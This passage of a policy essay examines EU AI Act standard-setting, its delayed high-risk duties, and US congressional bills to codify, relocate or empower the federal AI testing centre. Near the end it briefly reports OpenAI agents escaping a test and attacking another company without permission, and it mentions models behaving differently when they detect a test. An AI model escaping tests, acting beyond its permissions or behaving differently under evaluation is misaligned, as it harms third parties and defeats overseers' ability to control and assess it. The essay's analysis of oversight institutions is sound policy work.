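Enforcing EU rules against American companies risks retaliation from the United States. When the Commission announced fines of €890 million for Google under a different digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission fined Google anyway, which is some evidence that it can withstand such pressure. Ordering an AI model off the European market would be a harder decision than fining a search company, because European firms would lose a tool they use.

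The AI Office has clearly done safety work, and it began using its powers within weeks. It has not yet had to choose between that work and good relations with Washington. Opening a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a modest sign of independence, and ordering either company to forgo a profitable release would be a strong one.

### How a private standard gets legal force

The rules for "high-risk" AI depend on standards bodies. A system is high-risk if its mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, as with software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The Act sets only general requirements for these systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no number given.

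The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the details. CEN writes European standards for most industries and CENELEC for electrical technology, and their members are national standards bodies. In 2021 the two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission sent its request in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including logging, cybersecurity, data quality and human oversight.

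Experts join the committee through their national standards body and write the drafts. Seven officials from DG CNECT, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit, attend as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they cannot vote or write the text. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how well they have involved small firms and civil society.

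Once national bodies have approved a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). The burden of proof falls on public authorities, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

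A presumption of compliance gives a standard nearly the force of law. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way, but few are likely to want the extra cost and risk.

These standards have little direct bearing on frontier models, whose developers mostly follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, though Meta has refused to sign it. They matter here because they show what happens when a government gives a public goal to a body that does the same basic work as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

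### Consensus and who takes part in it

The European Commission described standard-setting as "market driven and consensus-based" in its reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Both priorities are built into how standards are written. Companies adopt a standard only if they can use it at a reasonable cost, so the engineers who write it learn to ask whether a factory could follow it. Consensus means experts keep negotiating until no important group still objects. If a large industry opposes a strict limit, the standard is therefore likely to require instead that each company choose and document its own limit.

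An existing standard can differ greatly from what a legislature wants. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, helps organisations manage their AI. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new one.

The membership of JTC 21 also favours industry. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of the 143 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent for civil society groups. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because people who build AI systems know which requirements are practical. But companies can pay employees to attend years of meetings, which most charities can't afford. An EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts in digital standards,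 or less than €8,000 each on average.

The same group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations in May 2025. The Commission answered that it held no documents showing them and did not directly receive meeting agendas or minutes. It therefore relied on CEN and CENELEC to tell it whether the committee was balanced, although its own officials attended the meetings.

The campaigners complained to the Ombudsman, who opened the inquiry that September. They relied on a 2016 ruling, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated such standards as part of EU law and referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work. The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the result, but said it had no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that met the legal requirements.

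### Late standards and a later law

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, and by the autumn several drafts were still far from ready. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the first vote by national bodies could skip the usual second vote. They aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

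These measures gave up some consensus for speed. The second vote lets national bodies judge the final text after the committee has dealt with their comments, and outside experts have less influence over a small drafting group. Because these organisations' authority rests on broad agreement, the change suggests that they took the delay seriously.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, notes that the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two or three years after the Act entered into force in August 2024, depending on the type of system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, arguing that companies could not reasonably comply without standards. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives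 the new dates.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lack of standards did not legally require a delay, because the duties are in the Act and following a standard is voluntary. The practical case for a delay was stronger. Each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, which would have favored large companies because they can afford better lawyers. Regulators would also have had to judge each system without a common benchmark.

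The Commission could instead have written its own "common specifications" under Article 41, which give companies the same presumption. Article 41 allows this if a standards body misses its deadline or if a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Writing them would have taken the Commission's staff a long time, and industry would probably have objected. But legislators had foreseen that standards might be late, and the Commission still proposed a postponement.

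The delay somewhat resembles the Forest Service case, in which officials cited a lack of data as a reason not to change course. Nobody has shown that JTC 21 was slow on purpose, and the first standards of this kind were always going to be difficult to write. Still, many of the companies with employees on the committee benefited from the delay. The Commission's original proposal would have strengthened the incentive to delay, because the duties would have started only once the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Because the dates are now fixed, a committee can no longer postpone the law by working slowly unless legislators agree to move the dates again.

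The same package of amendments moved faster where the harm was specific and visible. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, a ban that was clear without a technical standard.

### Whether engineers should decide acceptable risk

Critics argue that standards bodies cannot settle questions about rights. Defenders usually reply that these bodies have settled difficult questions about safety for decades. Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to essential requirements and left the details to standards. A committee that sets the minimum size of a toy's parts is also deciding how much risk of choking to accept, and few people think a parliament would do it better.

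Technical work has always involved judgments about acceptable risk, as the reply says, but the argument is weaker when applied to rights. People who write a toy standard agree on what they are trying to prevent and can count injuries, whereas people who write a standard on discrimination may disagree about what counts as harm.

Two measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and that 100 of the men and 60 of the women meet its requirements. A screening program accepts 80 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so 80 men and 48 women pass. Qualified men and women had the same chance, but 40 per cent of all the men passed and only 24 per cent of all the women. To make those two rates equal, the employer would have to accept some women who don't meet the requirements or reject more of the men who do. The requirements themselves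 might also be unfair.

Engineers can measure all these rates accurately, but choosing which of them the law should protect is a political and legal decision. A committee on which companies and consultancies hold more than half the seats has no special right to make it.

JTC 21 could avoid the choice by writing a standard about procedure. Companies would have to test for unequal results, record what they found and explain their decision. Like NEPA, such a standard would let a company study a harm carefully and then go ahead. The presumption of conformity adds a further problem. An authority that thought a hiring system discriminated would have to overcome the company's evidence that it had followed the approved procedure. (Europe's separate laws against discrimination would still apply.)

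The criticism therefore holds for part of the work. JTC 21 is probably the best place to write the rules on logging and cybersecurity, which are close to what standards bodies already do. For data quality and human oversight, legislators or the Commission could decide what result they want and ask the committee how to measure it.

The Commission's review is meant to catch a standard that gets this wrong. In February 2025 about a dozen officials read all the drafts, and the Commission concluded that it had enough expertise to judge the final versions without outside consultants. It can refuse to give a weak standard legal effect, but if the standard arrives shortly before December 2027, refusing it would leave companies without guidance when the duties begin. The Commission has already treated a lack of guidance as a reason to postpone the law.

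## Proposals to protect, move or replace the AI testing bodies

The European Union has a law written for taking dangerous AI models off the market, but British ministers have not committed to one. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, members of Congress proposed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026. Some would protect or strengthen the government's testing centre, and others would give its work to a different body. None of the bills on testing frontier models had become law by early December.

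### Writing the centre into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the US centre the basis in law it lacks. The June draft would require the Commerce Secretary to maintain a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, which would in effect be the existing centre under its fourth name.

The director would evaluate frontier models from American developers and from hostile countries, negotiate voluntary testing agreements, and look for weaknesses such as jailbreaks. The draft lists cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but not loss of control, though the director could evaluate any AI system that seemed relevant.

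The most useful clause would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Under it, the director would have had a right to attend the meetings during the dispute over Fable, though nobody would have had to take the director's advice.

The draft leaves several of the centre's weaknesses in place. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the White House could again force one out within days. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so officials could still stop the reports. The draft also gives the centre a statutory duty to ensure continued American leadership in AI research and development. The multitask model predicts that this duty would draw effort away from safety, because a comparison of American and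 Chinese AI models is much easier to show a committee than a disaster the centre prevented.

Another clause would prevent any government, federal or local, from using information that a developer gives the centre to regulate the company's related activities. Developers would probably share more under such a promise. But if the centre found a dangerous flaw in a model that a company had lent it, the Commerce Department might be unable to act on the finding. (Lawyers could argue over whether a test result counts as information the company provided.)

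The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, although a separate spending bill would have to provide the money. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee limits how much such bills can authorise, and the limit was then $20 million, according to Transformer. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the 15-person limit on experts the centre could hire outside normal civil service pay rules. That limit may matter as much as the budget, because the centre competes with AI companies for staff.

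The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, but no full House vote had been reported by December. A similar Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, dates from 26 February and has two sponsors from each party, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee postponed work on its AI bills in July because members could not agree on a package.

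Some of these supporters want different things from the centre. Obernolte told a hearing early in 2026 that it was unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency. Kratsios, of the White House science office, agreed that Congress should put the centre into law, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he said NIST is "really good at" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). A centre that wrote standards and tested very little could satisfy much of the bill. The section protecting the centre would also expire five years after it became law.

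### Which department would be a better host

The bill also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST, either into another Commerce agency or as a separate agency within the department. The Secretary would have a stake in the outcome. Two people familiar with the committee's talks told Transformer that some members had considered moving the centre outside Commerce, to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Those members worried that Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety.

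The conflict is real, but each alternative also has an older priority. An independent agency within Commerce would have its own budget and more standing than an office inside a laboratory. But its head would still answer to a secretary whose job is to help American companies sell their products, and the agency might lose the daily contact with NIST's measurement scientists that makes the centre good at testing. Carrigan raised the same doubt about splitting up offshore regulators whose tasks overlap.

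The Energy Department has the best technical case for hosting the centre. Its national laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they have staff with security clearances, powerful computers and long experience of handling dangerous knowledge. But the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the centre would be testing its host's partners. The department also promotes nuclear power, which benefits when data centres need more electricity.

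The War Department wants to use advanced models itself. Its officials would care much more about whether an adversary could steal or sabotage a model than about a danger that would delay one they wanted. Given the department's quarrel with Anthropic, a testing centre housed there might come under pressure to treat a developer's limits on military use as a defect.

State Department diplomats could use test results to negotiate with China or allies, and they have reason to care about risks that cross borders. They would also have reason to withhold an embarrassing finding during a negotiation. The department has few of the engineers or computers that testing requires, so the centre would depend on other agencies for both.

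Energy looks the most promising of these hosts for testing weapons-related risks, but it isn't obviously better for testing loss-of-control risks, where the most relevant skill is knowing how AI models behave.

### What the Homeland Security merger cost

Reorganising agencies costs money, as with the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress passed the law in November 2002, and the department absorbed most of its 22 agencies, with about 170,000 employees, the following March. The Bush administration had expected savings from ending duplication to pay for the change, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2002 that setting up the department would cost about $3 billion over five years.

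The GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. It warned that changes on this scale usually take five to seven years. Twenty years later, the department's computer systems and financial management were still on the list.

Three billion dollars for 170,000 people is about $18,000 each. At that rate, moving a testing centre with 50 staff would cost less than $1 million, so cost is a weak objection to moving it. Time is a stronger objection, since a move that took five years would last as long as the House bill would keep the centre in existence. A small team can move much faster than 22 agencies, but it can also lose its expertise faster, because a few resignations may be enough.

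The 2002 law did contain a safeguard that an AI bill could copy. The Coast Guard, which joined the new department, also rescues sailors and polices fishing. Congress ordered the department to keep those missions intact and told its inspector general to review them every year. A law that moved AI testing into a security department could similarly protect research on loss of control by naming it in the text and requiring someone outside the centre to check on it.

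### Giving someone the power to act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), slightly more than Britain's institute receives. Developers would publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and submit to audits by "independent verification organizations" overseen by the Commerce Department (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026)).

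One section would move the centre out of NIST and have it license these auditors. A developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The centre therefore couldn't stop a model, but it could put a careless auditor out of business, which is more power than it has now. It would also face new pressure, because if it licensed too few auditors, developers could not comply with the law and would complain to Congress about delay, much as reactor builders complained about the NRC.

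The draft would also have barred states from regulating AI models for three years, so it lost most of its Democratic support. Its sponsors then turned parts of it into separate bills. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the draft's independent audits and requires developers to report serious incidents.

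It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover a model's development, its use inside the company and its release, none of which export law clearly covered. The Secretary would have to make a finding about the danger, so the centre's tests could inform the decision. But the Secretary heads a department that promotes growth, and "imminent" is a demanding standard for a danger that experts may dispute until it happens.

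The American AI Security Act, a bill from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days to review their most powerful models before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

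That deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it also makes safety depend on the agency's budget, because an agency with too few reviewers would approve models by default. The agency also has mixed motives because its main work is spying. It has long collected undisclosed software flaws for its own use, so a model that finds them is both a threat and a useful tool.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department or face fines of at least $1 million a day. It explicitly covers loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation.

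A narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have the department's laboratories spend seven years testing AI models for nuclear risks. They would look for sensitive nuclear information, ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and deceptive or unpredictable behaviour. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to cooperate (KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*). The bill builds on work the laboratories already do, so it would face less internal resistance than a general programme, but it would not cover most other dangers.

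| Bill | Who would test or audit | Must developers take part? | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The existing centre | No | House Science Committee approved it, 25 June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | The existing centre | No | Introduced in the Senate, 26 February 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Yes | Trahan rewriting it, November 2026 |
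| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Yes | Introduced 10 November 2026 and sent to two House committees |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Yes | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| ATOMIC Act | Energy Department laboratories | Yes, the largest | Introduced in the House |

All of these bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Obernolte has said House Republicans hope to pass his summer AI bill before then (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than its own rules and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will have about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate,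 well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

### Outside the departments

Some people would rather take the work away from departments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to AI companies, and fund the audits with fees from those companies. Today a developer can choose its own evaluators, limit what they see and drop them afterwards.

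An example with invented numbers shows why assigning auditors to developers might matter more than licensing them. Suppose an auditor earns $4 million a year from a developer and has a 50 per cent chance of losing the contract if it writes an honest but harsh report. That report costs the auditor $2 million on average. A lenient report costs it only $1 million on average, because there is a 5 per cent chance that the government will withdraw its licence, which is worth $20 million. If a clearinghouse assigns the work, the developer can't punish a harsh report by hiring someone else, and even a small risk to the licence makes honesty the better choice.

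The weak point is that joining would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, unless a law such as the FRONTIER Act required it to use an assigned auditor or large customers insisted on it. Accreditation also requires an agreed way to judge the testers' work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task like booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Someone would have to develop the methods first, and NIST is the obvious candidate.

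The Federation prefers a clearinghouse partly because it expects independent agencies to become less independent. It cites the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, about President Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can influence an "independent" agency almost as easily as a department. A president could also have some influence over the clearinghouse, since the government would oversee it, but the auditors would be private employees whom the president could not fire.

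Others still want a new agency, as the British parliamentary committees do. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The pause would make AI companies want Congress to create the regulator quickly, reversing their usual incentive. They would also want a weak regulator, and each month of delay would cost them enough to justify heavy lobbying. Trump opposes slowing AI development, so the bill has little chance of becoming law before 2029.

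A smaller proposal is to separate investigation from regulation. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to find out why major cyber incidents happened, including those involving AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not be used as a basis for legal liability (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Engineers might speak more freely to such a board, and it would have no approvals to defend. But CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would host the board, which might need to criticise CISA's own warnings and advice.

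### Safety under another name

None of these proposals helps an official whose minister isn't interested in safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests working with the priorities governments already have. Whittlestone gives three examples. A ministry focused on economic growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which also protects against engineered diseases. Testing units can spot useful technologies as well as threats. Any government has reason to prepare for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid.

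Her advice applies only if a policy "genuinely" serves the other goal. Advocates who hide their real purpose risk losing officials' trust, and the purpose would become clear anyway the first time the two goals conflicted. Relabeling safety work can change how much credit officials earn for it, but in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it can't make competing tasks complementary. A security ministry will gladly fund tests of a model's hacking skills. It has less reason to fund research into whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, unless someone can connect that research to an attack.

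Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) asked Congress to make the American institute permanent. Published that March, while the Trump administration was reviewing its predecessor's AI policies, the commentary defended the institute as a source of innovation and compared it to NIST's long-running facial recognition tests, which help customers choose a product. It also dismissed the danger of out-of-control AI as "science fantasy fears" that distracted policymakers from real problems. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. An institute that had closely followed the commentary's advice would have been good at measuring cyber skills but poorly prepared to explain why agents had used them without permission.

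Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter invites secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy also makes findings about catastrophic risks easier to ignore.

There is still a strong case for working with existing priorities where there is no law and little political interest. Britain's institute kept its research on loss of control by labelling it as security work, and might have lost much more without that label. The risk is that a team gradually stops proposing work it can't describe in its ministry's terms. A testing body could guard against this by reserving a fixed share of its budget for studying risks its own scientists choose, and publishing what it spent.

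Whittlestone also advises drafting stronger laws now, so they are ready when an incident makes politicians want them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI similarly expects long quiet periods broken by short bursts of legislation. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, began with a proposal for a homeland security agency, made early in 2001 by a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. Congress largely ignored the proposal until the September 11 attacks.
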